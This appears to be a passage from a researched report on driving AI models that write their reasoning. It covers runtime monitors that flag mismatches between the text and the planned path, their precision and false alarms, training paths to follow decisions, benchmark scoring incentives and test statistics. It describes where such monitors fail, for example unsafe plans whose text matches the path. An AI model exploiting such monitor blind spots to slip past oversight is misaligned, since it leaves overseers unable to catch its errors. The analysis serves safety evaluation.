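A driving model's text could help catch errors even if it doesn't determine the path. If a model writes that it will stop for a red light and then plans a path through the junction, something has gone wrong. A runtime monitor, software that checks the system's outputs while it drives, could raise an alarm before the car acts on the plan. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5. Mismatches between text and path did point to danger, but most were harmless, so a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily.

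### How often the text describes the scene correctly

A monitor can use the stated reasoning as a standard only if that reasoning is sound. Yu and colleagues collected DriveAlignBench, a dataset of 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory, from simulated drives through scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real recordings. They counted the reasoning as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and justified that manoeuvre. Annotators judged this from the video, without looking at the trajectory.

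A third of the texts (50) failed. Of these, 43 misdescribed the scene, 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 were illogical (some failed in two ways). One text proposed keeping a distance from a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. Another proposed nudging left around a vehicle while a car was coming the other way.

| Decision in the text | Reliable texts |
|---|---|
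| Keep lane | 61 of 75 (81%) |
| Hold a set speed | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 (77%) |
| Look for a gap | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Change lane | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Yield | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Accelerate to overtake | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The text was least reliable for the manoeuvres that depend most on other drivers, though some manoeuvres had very few examples. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the overall failure rate of one third doesn't apply to ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second person checked ten and agreed on nine.

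On the road, software would have to detect the unreliable texts, a problem Yu and colleagues leave open. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) partly addresses it by comparing ORION's answers about the scene with the output of its own object detector. The two disagreed about whether there was a hazard ahead in 12.9 percent of the frames the researchers could score, and the language part was wrong in 84 percent of those disagreements. A monitor could therefore treat the text as unreliable in such cases. When the two disagreed about whether a red light applied to the car, the language part was wrong only 51 percent of the time, so a monitor could not use the disagreement to determine which was right.

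### Measuring the path from the lane

Of the 100 paths with reliable text, 74 matched the text. The other 26 contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or clearly departed from it.

Software can misjudge such cases on bends, a problem that may have distorted Manalu and colleagues' count of left and right moves. In one scene, the model wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin, and the car did move 1.5 m left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. But because the lane bent right, the path ended 6.58 m to the right of where the car had been pointing, which looks like a contradiction if the bend is ignored.

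Yu and colleagues built three monitors. The simplest uses a list of 200 phrases to turn the text into standard labels, derives labels from the path's speed and curvature, and checks that the two sets of labels match. The second gives the text and the path's raw positions and speeds to another model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The third, lane-aware monitor also uses a detailed map to give the judge the path's distance from the lane centre at each point. To find the right lane, it tries every route the map allows and picks the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from the path. A car that took the wrong branch at a junction could therefore appear centred, although the judge still receives the raw positions and the change of heading.

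The researchers scored the monitors with F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall R (the share of real mismatches that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The best monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.81. Its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.38 for the phrase list.

| Judge | F1, raw positions | F1, with lane information | Median time per check, with lane information |
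|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane information helped every judge, mainly by preventing false alarms on bends. The small Qwen model with lane information did better than Opus without it. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new information, so the gain comes from both changes together.

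Alpamayo can produce a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev, a commercial model that outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, is the only judge in the table that comes close to that pace, but it is also the least accurate. DeepSeek could check only about one in every 38 plans.

The judges also made mistakes that lane information can't fix. Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping at a few centimetres per second. It rejected "keep distance" because the car sped up slightly, although its input didn't include the gap to the vehicle ahead. Checking claims about yielding or merging behind someone would also require this missing information about other road users.

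### How many mismatches are dangerous

Annotators also judged whether each trajectory would create a hazard if the car followed it. For the 100 pairs with reliable text, the results were:

| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path does not match the text | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Path matches the text | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Mismatched paths were unsafe in 27 percent of cases and matching ones in 3 percent, so a mismatch is a useful warning. But even a perfect mismatch detector would raise 19 alarms on safe paths and miss two of the nine unsafe ones. The monitor with Opus as its judge almost reached this limit. It raised alarms on the same seven unsafe paths and on 18 safe ones, so a better judge would hardly improve it as a safety monitor. The limit arises because most mismatches are harmless, as when the stated plan is to change lanes but the car stays in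 its lane.

The monitor's test also left out the 50 pairs with unreliable text, which contained eight of the dataset's 17 unsafe paths. If a model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and plans to drive on, the text matches the path, so the monitor raises no alarm.

Because nine unsafe paths is a small sample, Yu and colleagues added 15 more from hazardous or unusual scenes, all with reliable text. Ten of these 15 paths did not match their text. The monitors raised an alarm on 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and lane information made no clear difference. The set contains no safe paths, so it can't be used to measure the false alarm rate. Its labels are also less certain, because a second annotator initially agreed about the text's reliability in only 13 of 19 candidate cases.

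### What a false alarm costs

In ordinary driving, unsafe plans should be much rarer than 9 in 100, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, and a perfect mismatch detector still flags 78 percent of unsafe plans and 21 percent of safe ones, as in the table. In 100,000 plans, it would flag 78 of the 100 unsafe plans and about 20,900 safe ones, or roughly 270 false alarms for every useful alarm. Harmless mismatches may also be rarer on ordinary roads, but unless they were very much rarer, false alarms would still far outnumber useful ones.

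The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the car responds. If a car at 25 m/s brakes to a stop at 3 m/s² and then speeds up again at 2 m/s², it loses about 10 seconds. At one false alarm a minute, it loses about ten minutes an hour. Harder braking loses less time but can cause a rear-end crash, as in the earlier example of needless braking. Easing off the accelerator or asking the model for a new plan does far less harm, so a car can do either on weaker evidence.

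Developers can choose the alarm threshold according to what an alarm will trigger. When only the lowest score of 1 raised an alarm, 77 to 88 percent of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were real mismatches, but it found only 27 to 42 percent of all mismatches. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for disruptive responses, such as a fallback manoeuvre. When any score up to 4 raised an alarm, the monitor found at least 92 percent of the mismatches, but only 30 to 45 percent of its alarms were correct. That is good enough for logging plans that engineers will review later.

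Waiting for two flagged plans in a row also helps. With Qwen as the judge, this raised precision from 58 to 88 percent but lowered recall from 88 to 60 percent. The wait adds only a tenth of a second if the judge can check plans as fast as they arrive, but Qwen is too slow to do that.

Yu and colleagues tested the alarms only on recorded plans, so their study can't show whether acting on an alarm makes driving safer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measured that effect in CARLA, on routes with and without unfamiliar hazards. The driving network in this experiment produced no text. A rule-based check scored the network's proposed paths for collisions, time to collision, staying on the road and progress, and the car braked if no path passed.

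| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| Brakes if no path passes | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Also corrects errors in the detected scene | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Also tries recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Braking at every rejection prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often, so slightly fewer routes succeeded. Correcting the detected scene improved both results, because the check then missed fewer road users and reacted to fewer objects that weren't there. The recovery manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or going around an obstacle, got the car moving again but led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking did. The unchecked network still had far more collisions than either.

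A language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the recovery manoeuvres, and the same check had to approve each one. When the system picked manoeuvres at random, it had 0.210 collisions per route and succeeded on 73 percent of routes, worse than simply braking. The language model needs seconds to choose, but the car has usually braked by then, so the model has more time than a monitor that must judge every plan.

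Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules had a similar drawback in the same simulator. When the researchers added braking at unsafe distances to the driving network, its success rate fell from 63.8 to 55.6 percent over 160 routes, each driven once.

### Monitors that ignore the text

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that compares the planned path with the predicted movements of everything around the car. It projects each vehicle's motion 3 seconds ahead from its current speed, acceleration and steering, and assumes that pedestrians keep walking as they are. To allow for errors, it gradually enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles to twice their size. It counts it as a hazard when the outlines overlap and the predicted collision isn't moving further into the future. It also watches for missed stop signals and for a car that has stopped without reason.

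When four of the last five checks find a collision or stop-signal hazard, a conventional program takes over. It follows the Intelligent Driver Model, can steer around fixed obstacles, and hands control back after 20 clear checks in a row. In the CARLA simulator, the monitor triggered a takeover before 94 percent of violations, and 64 percent of takeovers were necessary. With one of the driving networks, UniAD, successful routes rose from 14 to 40 percent and collisions fell from 10.7 to 4.9 per kilometre. The car also got stuck less often because the program did more than brake.

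The best text-based monitor detected unsafe plans with a precision of 28 percent and a recall of 78 percent. The comparison favours ARGUS, because the networks it monitored crashed 8 to 11 times per kilometre, and an alarm is much more likely to be right when the driving is that poor. Nobody seems to have run both monitors on the same plans. Yu and colleagues explain that their simulator doesn't supply the traffic-light states and road boundaries that ARGUS needs.

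Yu and colleagues compared their monitors with two simple ones that ignore the text. One raised an alarm whenever another road user was in the area the car could reach within 2 seconds. It caught four of the nine unsafe paths and flagged 33 safe ones. The other looked for unusual camera images, and its better version caught three unsafe paths and flagged 16 safe ones. Both did worse than the best text-based monitor, but Yu and colleagues treat them as reference points and expect stronger monitors that ignore the text to catch more.

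ARGUS has the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. In a test on ten routes with UniAD, taking over after a single positive check caught every violation, but only 30 percent of the takeovers were necessary. Requiring eight positive checks out of ten doubled that share but missed half the violations. Waiting for several checks also takes longer on real hardware than in the simulator. Each check took 365 milliseconds, nearly all of it to build a picture of the scene from the cameras, so four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 36 m.

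The two kinds of monitor can miss different errors. A mismatch monitor passes an unsafe path if it matches the text, but a check against predicted traffic can catch it. The mismatch monitor can flag a path that differs from the manoeuvre described in the text, even if that path will hit nothing within 3 seconds. The traffic check can also use its own perception, whereas the text and the path come from the same model and often share its mistakes.

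### Training the path to follow the decision

Developers can also try to remove the mismatches in training. Zhang and colleagues did this with Commit2Drive, which builds on an earlier driving model, MindDrive. They found that MindDrive's training labels matched what the example driver did next in only 40 percent of frames, so the model had learned to state decisions that had little to do with the driving.

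Commit2Drive states one of four decisions about speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as the speed to reach. A fixed rule can assign one of these decisions to any 3-second path. The path counts as a stop if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s, as slowing or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and otherwise as keeping speed. Commit2Drive uses this rule to label the training drives, so every label agrees with the motion it describes.

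That alone would not make the planner use the decision. If each scene comes with only one decision and one trajectory, the planner can learn the trajectory from the scene and ignore the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore created alternative trajectories that follow the same path at different speeds. For a car at 8 m/s, the alternatives are to hold 8 m/s, slow to 5.6 m/s, accelerate to 9.5 m/s or stop after about 10 m. They discarded any that would hit another road user or break a rule at a red light or stop sign, and trained the planner to produce each remaining trajectory when given the matching decision. Only the decision then determines which trajectory the planner should produce.

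When the researchers forced a different decision on Commit2Drive, its planned path followed that decision in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. Without the alternative drives, the share of frames in which Commit2Drive's plan contradicted its decision rose from 2 to 25 percent. The table compares three models on the same ten simulated routes, including SimLingo, another model that comments on its driving.

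| Model | Decision contradicts the plan | Decision contradicts the car's actual motion |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

The last column is less encouraging. Commit2Drive makes a new decision at every step, often replacing the last one before the car has carried it out. An investigator reading its log would find that the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds contradicted the stated decision about half the time. SimLingo's comments often did not match its plans, but they described what the car actually did much better.

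Commit2Drive succeeded on 55.9 percent of the full test's 220 routes. MindDrive succeeded on 46.6 percent when Zhang and colleagues ran it, but its developers had reported 55.1 percent, so the improvement in driving may be small. Commit2Drive also covers only speed. The navigation command selects the path's direction, so the method doesn't help with lane changes, where Alpamayo's text was often unreliable.

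### When the decision is wrong

Commit2Drive's planner also follows wrong decisions, as Alpamayo 1.5 did with injected sentences. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct decisions for recorded scenes, 0.50 percent of its planned paths led to a collision within 3 seconds, compared with 1.31 percent when the decisions came from an earlier version of their model. A planner trained without the alternative drives often ignored the decision. It had more collisions with correct decisions (1.08 percent) but slightly fewer with the earlier model's (1.16 percent). It still scored worse in closed-loop driving, so following the decisions did more good than harm in that test.

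If a model's stated decisions are less reliable than its planned paths, forcing the path to match the decision would make its driving worse. In recorded scenes where MindDrive's decision and path disagreed, the decision was wrong in 71 percent of cases and the path in 13 percent. Making the path follow the decision would usually have replaced a good plan with a bad one, and braking at each mismatch would usually have interrupted a good plan.

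Commit2Drive has only a limited defence against wrong decisions. While driving, it rules out keeping speed or accelerating if its own perception detects a red light for its lane. It has no equivalent rule for collisions, because the collision check used in training relied on recordings of what the other road users did next. If it decides to keep its speed towards a pedestrian it has overlooked, the planner will very probably follow that decision, and a mismatch monitor will not detect the error.

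The design makes it easy for another program to overrule the decision. Zhang and colleagues added two rules, one for red lights and one that orders a stop when the time to collision is too short. The rules made 28 percent of the decisions on the ten routes, and the planner carried out 7,372 of 7,375. The driving score changed little, from 53.1 to 51.6 out of 100. The researchers did not evaluate how good the rules were, because they wanted only to show that rules can take over without retraining. Like the formal checks, these rules can respond only to what the car detects.

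## How much can tests prove?

A benchmark score combines safety and progress in one number, so its formula decides how much progress can make up for a crash. In CARLA, each route earns a driving score:

score = R / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

R is the percentage of the route the car completed, n is the number of infractions of each kind, and c is the penalty for that kind. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists penalties of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a fixed object, 0.40 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign. Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic carries a penalty of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route.

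A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 100 / 1.7 = 58.8. A car that drives faultlessly for 58.8 percent of the route, then stops safely and stays there, gets the same score. The formula can even give reckless driving a higher expected score than stopping. If a car covers 70 percent of its route without an infraction and then stops at a difficult junction, it scores 70. If it drives on and finishes the route, it scores 100, or 58.8 if it hits a vehicle on the way. A planner that maximised its expected score would drive on as long as the chance of that collision was below about 73 percent.

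Older versions had the opposite fault. Each infraction multiplied the score by a factor, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Under that rule, a car that hits a vehicle in every tenth of the route scores 7.2 points if it stops after a fifth of the route and 0.6 if it finishes. Entrants noticed that they could score higher by stopping early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same car now scores 8.3 for stopping and 12.5 for finishing. However, later crashes now lower the score very little, because the first vehicle collision on a completed route takes away 41 points and the tenth about one.

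### Bench2Drive and AlpaSim

*VLADriveBench* describes Bench2Drive as the most widely adopted closed-loop benchmark. It has 220 short routes in CARLA, each with one dangerous situation, such as a car cutting in. The other traffic reacts to the ego vehicle, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *BLUE* reports that the driving score still multiplies the penalties. The success rate is easier to interpret, because a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without any infractions.

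AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and generates new camera images as the car moves through them. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the scoring rule for AlpaSim's 2026 challenge. A car scores zero on a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 m from the human driver's route. Otherwise it scores p/0.8, capped at 1, where p is its progress as a share of the human's. A car that safely covers 58.8 percent of the human's distance therefore scores 0.735, while one that covers the full distance but hits a vehicle scores zero, although the two tie in CARLA.

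### Planners with and without language

The Bench2Drive figures below come from *BLUE*, except those for AgentWorld, a VLA model from November 2026 described in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| System | Uses language | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorld | yes | 61.4% | 81.2 |
| SimLingo | yes | 67.3% | 85.1 |
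| TransFuser++ | no | 67.3% | 84.2 |
| BevAD | no | 72.7% | 88.1 |
| TakeVLA | yes | 73.7% | 89.7 |
| BLUE | in some frames | 76.2% | 90.6 |
| TFv6 | no | not given | 95.0 |
| BridgeDrive | no | not given | 96.3 |

The top two planners don't use language. They also use lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, which may explain part of their lead over the camera-only models. BevAD uses only cameras and performs about as well as TakeVLA. Claims to the best result need checking against a full list. BLUE's paper claims a new state of the art but leaves TFv6 and BridgeDrive out of its main comparison, although a later table includes both. AgentWorld leads its own table, where the strongest competing model is AutoVLA, with a success rate of 57.7 percent.

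Developers wanted language models to help with rare situations, but many benchmarks test those poorly because they reuse scenarios from training. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a familiar CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. Across seven models, the success rate was on average 22.8 percent lower, in relative terms, on the altered routes. SimLingo, which has a language model, fell from 79.3 to 55.0 percent, and TransFuser++, which has none, fell from 78.5 to 61.1 percent. ORION, another model with language, lost less, but it succeeded on only 52 percent of the familiar routes. In this test, the models with language had no clear advantage in unfamiliar scenes.

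The gap is wider in AlpaSim. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) compares its own camera planner with other systems, using scores out of 100. The planner is unrelated to the runtime monitor of the same name.

| Planner | Parameters | Uses language | Score | Distance per at-fault crash or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTRS-Dense | 81 million | no | 52.9 | 0.66 km |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10.5 billion | yes | 55.3 | 0.94 km |
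| TransFuser-K1 | 68 million | no | 78.4 | 1.44 km |
| ARGUS+ | 99 million | no | 87.3 | 2.84 km |

The comparison is uneven because ARGUS+ learned to interpret camera images partly in scenes rebuilt for AlpaSim, and Gao and colleagues report that the challenge organisers trained their TransFuser model in the simulator too. The table also omits Alpamayo 2. NVIDIA's own figures for Alpamayo aren't directly comparable with these, because NVIDIA's protocol counts an incident only while the car is within 4 m of the recorded path (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, 2026).

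Familiarity with the simulator can matter more than the design of the planner. In tests by Gao and colleagues, AutoVLA scored 18.5 out of 100 in AlpaSim, while their own planner, Lao Siji, which has no language model, scored 90.7. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, AutoVLA scored slightly higher, 89.2 to 88.7. All four research planners that had never trained in AlpaSim failed at least half of its scenes. Gao and colleagues warn that such scores partly measure how much the simulator's images differ from those the model trained on.

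A test score also reflects the performance of the whole system, including its conventional parts. Lao Siji has a simple rule that limits its speed according to the vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed that rule and two minor ones but kept the same neural network, front collisions rose from 15 to 76 in 433 scenes.

### One model, with the language switched on and off

Comparing different planners can't isolate the effect of language, because they also differ in sensors, training and size. *BLUE* offers a cleaner test by running the same model, SimLingo, on Bench2Drive both with and without writing about the scene before it plans. *BLUE* also trains a small network, the gate, to predict from SimLingo's internal values when the model should write.

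| When SimLingo wrote text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| In nearly every frame | 66.9% |
| Never | 69.6% |
| In a random fifth of frames | 70.0% |
| In about a fifth of frames, chosen by the gate | 76.2% |

Writing text all the time was no better than never writing it. The 2.7-point difference is too small to prove harm, since SimLingo's success rate varied by about 2 points between full runs of the benchmark. The gate's gain is much larger. The gate beat a random choice of about the same number of frames by 6 points, so text does seem to help at certain moments.

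Those moments are hard to identify from the outside. The researchers classified text as helpful on 14.5 percent of routes, harmful on 23.6 percent and without clear effect on the rest. Gates that switched the text on at high speed or on complex routes did little better than gates that switched it on at random. A gate trained for SimLingo also did not raise the success rate of CriticVLA, another driving model.

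Some of the helpful and harmful labels must be due to chance. If a route succeeds half the time in either mode, five runs in each mode will produce different success rates about three-quarters of the time. The gate's result is better evidence, because the researchers trained the gate on different routes from the ones they tested it on.

Repeating the comparison with ReCogDrive on NAVSIM gave scores of 84.1 with language and 86.0 without. But ReCogDrive writes its path as text in one mode and uses a separate planner in the other, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

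### What 30 clean runs leave open

If a car fails in a fraction p of all trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When testers have seen no failures, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5 percent. That p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and, when it is small, is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

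A tester who sees no failures in 30 runs still can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 runs without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. SanDRA's 30 clean runs in each kind of traffic came from only ten starting scenes. If runs from the same scene always had the same outcome, the 30 runs would count as only ten, and the limit would be 26 percent. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the runs would count as 15, and the limit would be 18 percent.

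The uncertainty is wider when some runs end in failure. Gemma crashed six times in 100 highway-fast runs, which is compatible with a true crash rate of roughly 3 to 12 percent. Anvar and colleagues gave every driver the same scenes, which makes comparisons more precise because no driver gets an easier set. But even with 433 shared scenes, Gao and colleagues treat a difference between two versions of their planner as real only if it is above 2 points, or 3.4 points if they trained each version just once.

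### Hundreds of millions of miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that the same arithmetic requires an almost impossible amount of test driving. The recent US rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, a test fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles (400 million km) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

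Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that, at the death rate they used, a test would need 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

Showing that a car is safer than a human driver is harder still. If the car's true death rate were 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 12 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving that the rate is lower at all. Driving that far would take the 100 cars more than 500 years.

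Before deployment, therefore, mileage alone can't show whether the cars are safe. Crash records from large fleets can eventually cover enough miles, but only after the public has shared the road with the cars.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Most driving involves no danger, so testers can skip it and stage the dangerous moments. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 km. If the ego vehicle gets through 3,000 varied simulated cut-ins without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its crash rate of one in 1,000 cut-ins, or one crash from this cause in 10 million km. Collecting the same evidence on the road would take 30 million km. A search program can also adjust speeds and gaps until the ego vehicle fails, which shows engineers what to repair.

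Converting a failure rate per cut-in to a rate per kilometre requires knowing how often cut-ins happen, which a search for failures doesn't measure. Such a search also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to include. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked a road with a wall, which in four of five cases carried a full-size picture of a road. The four models they examined closely scored zero, after nearly perfect scores on the matching ordinary routes. SimLingo planned to drive into the picture and correctly identified a car in it. A failure in a staged scene is meaningless if the scene was impossible to survive. To check that the altered routes were drivable, the researchers tested them with a rule-based program that had exact knowledge of the scene, and it succeeded on 95.3 percent of them.

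Simulators built from recordings of real drives offer realistic roads and images without the danger of road testing. Some evidence suggests that their images are good enough for ranking planners. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, four types of planner kept the same order across 501 scenes when the researchers replaced AlpaSim's image generator. But agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either predicts crash rates on real roads.

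The traffic is a weaker point, because cars in AlpaSim's challenge replay their recorded movements and never brake for the ego vehicle, so a cautious car gets hit from behind. In highway-env, by contrast, a slow car has nobody behind it. *AETHER* (2026) finds that in replayed traffic, collisions are systematically blamed on the planner under test. A planner can also adapt to such traffic. In tests with simplified drawn images, an early version of ARGUS scored 61.1 in AlpaSim. Further training in replayed traffic raised this to 89.3 but lowered its score in HUGSIM, another simulator built from recordings, from 75.7 to 71.2. Some of the AlpaSim gain may have come from faster roads in the new training scenes, but some probably came from learning how this simulator behaves. AlpaSim's scoring also ignores traffic lights, so it can't detect a car running a red light.

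Less severe events, such as hard braking or a short time to collision, happen far more often than deaths, so a fairly small test can measure their rate precisely. But that rate is a useful measure of safety only if it correlates with the rate of serious crashes, and the correlation found for human drivers may not hold for software. For example, a car that overlooks a pedestrian doesn't brake hard, so its braking record doesn't show the problem until it hits someone.

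Standing still also improves such indicators. When Gao and colleagues ran seven planners in HUGSIM, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, scored best on avoiding collisions and on time to collision. But it often stalled and completed only 22 percent of its routes on average. After training, it completed 54 percent and scored worse on both safety measures.

### Answers that vary and models that change

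A conventional test assumes that the same input produces the same output, which is true of some planners. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) repeated 1,198 AlpaSim scenes with a planner that doesn't use language, and every result was identical. But a language model that samples its words at random can pass a scene once and fail it the next time. If it fails a scene once in 20 attempts, a single run misses the problem 95 percent of the time, and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Doing that for all 220 Bench2Drive routes would take about 13,000 runs.

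Engineers can fix the random seed to make a test repeatable, but they then see only one of the answers the model might give on the road. Removing the randomness from the model in the vehicle would help more, though a tiny change in a camera image could still change the answer.

Repeated attempts may not be independent either. In the car-park trial by Ramabadran and colleagues, each general-purpose model had up to three attempts within one conversation, so it could draw on its earlier mistakes. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and two of the four models improved materially between attempts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform on a road it had not driven before.

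Updates cause a larger problem. The 250 million miles would apply to only one version of the software, and developers replace driving models within months. Even a small change to the network can change how the car drives a lot. Lao Siji started as openpilot, and its final training moved the trained parameters by only 3.9 percent overall. That training and a small added module that reads the route raised the AlpaSim score from 37.7 to 90.7. An equally small change could make a car drive worse. Prompts count as part of the software too, since Ramabadran and colleagues found that the framing of the task and the format of the tool outputs could determine whether a model drove or refused.

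Developers can rerun a fixed set of scenes after each update, which quickly reveals large losses in performance but can easily miss small ones. *FlashDrive* (2026) sped up a VLA model and compared it with the original on 100 AlpaSim clips. The collision rate fell from 19 to 15 percent, and the paper concludes that the speed-up does not appear to compromise safety. Treated as two separate samples, those figures are compatible with anything from 14 fewer collisions per 100 clips to 6 more. A clip-by-clip comparison could narrow that range, but ruling out an increase as small as one crash per 1,000 clips would take many thousands of clips. Developers would then have to repeat the work for the next version.

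## What has happened on public roads?

Most of the published evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. But the cars use a language model only for advice in unusual scenes, so their record can't show whether a language model can drive safely.

### Which cars use a language model

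Waymo gives the clearest account of what its language model does. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that process each scene. A fast one combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images in rare or complicated scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is free, the fast network may find nothing in the way. The language model can then send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. A third network uses the output of both to plan the trajectory, and separate software checks the result. The car runs smaller versions of these models because the originals are too large.

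Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the language model's signals "hints". It says these models respond too slowly to control the car from moment to moment and understand space too poorly to drive alone. The labels on a diagram in Waymo's slides include "rationales" and text, but the diagram doesn't show whether the car writes explanations on the road or the models write them only in training.

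The evidence about other companies is weaker. The Chinese business article *物理AI重塑智驾* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) reports that version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) integrates Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The article cites no statement by Tesla and doesn't explain whether Grok affects the car's path or does something else, such as talking to passengers.

According to the same article, VLA models arrived in Chinese production cars in 2025 and 2026. A car described as using a VLA model may or may not write words before it acts. XPeng's X-Mind, for example, predicts how the scene will develop and uses those predictions as a visual chain of thought. Li Auto has merged its VLA team with the team that builds its general-purpose models, but the merger isn't evidence that its cars reason in writing on the road.

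Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all use models trained end to end, from sensor data to driving. This training doesn't require language. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, released in November 2026, can write explanations in the car, but its release doesn't show that any carmaker's customers are driving with it.

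| Company | Role of language in live driving | Basis | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Adviser in rare scenes | Company's own statements | Nobody in the car |
| XPeng | VLA model; X-Mind reasons in predicted images | Press report | Driver |
| Li Auto | Develops VLA models; written reasoning unconfirmed | Press report | Driver |
| Tesla | Unconfirmed | Press report | Driver, in FSD (Supervised) |
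| Wayve | Unconfirmed | Press report | Depends on the vehicle |
| Carmakers using NVIDIA's models | Unconfirmed | NVIDIA describes only the model | Depends on the vehicle |

The last column depends on the level of automation. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, explains the levels. At Level 2, the driver must always stay alert and ready to take over. At Level 3, which is still very rare, the driver can stop supervising in specified conditions but must respond when the car asks. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 and need no driver within their operating conditions. In August 2026, 巨潮WAVE still described Levels 3 and 4 as about to arrive, so buyers of XPeng's and Li Auto's cars generally remain responsible for supervising them.

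### The best safety record

The strongest independent comparison is by IIHS, with Eric Teoh as lead author. It covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver from 2021 to 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It compares them with the roughly 222 billion miles that everyone else drove in those places over the same period.

During the study period, Waymo had to report even minor scrapes to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, 68 percent fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate. Because 64 is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent due to chance alone.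 The choice of which crashes to count adds further uncertainty.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had driven little there. Overall, injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent.

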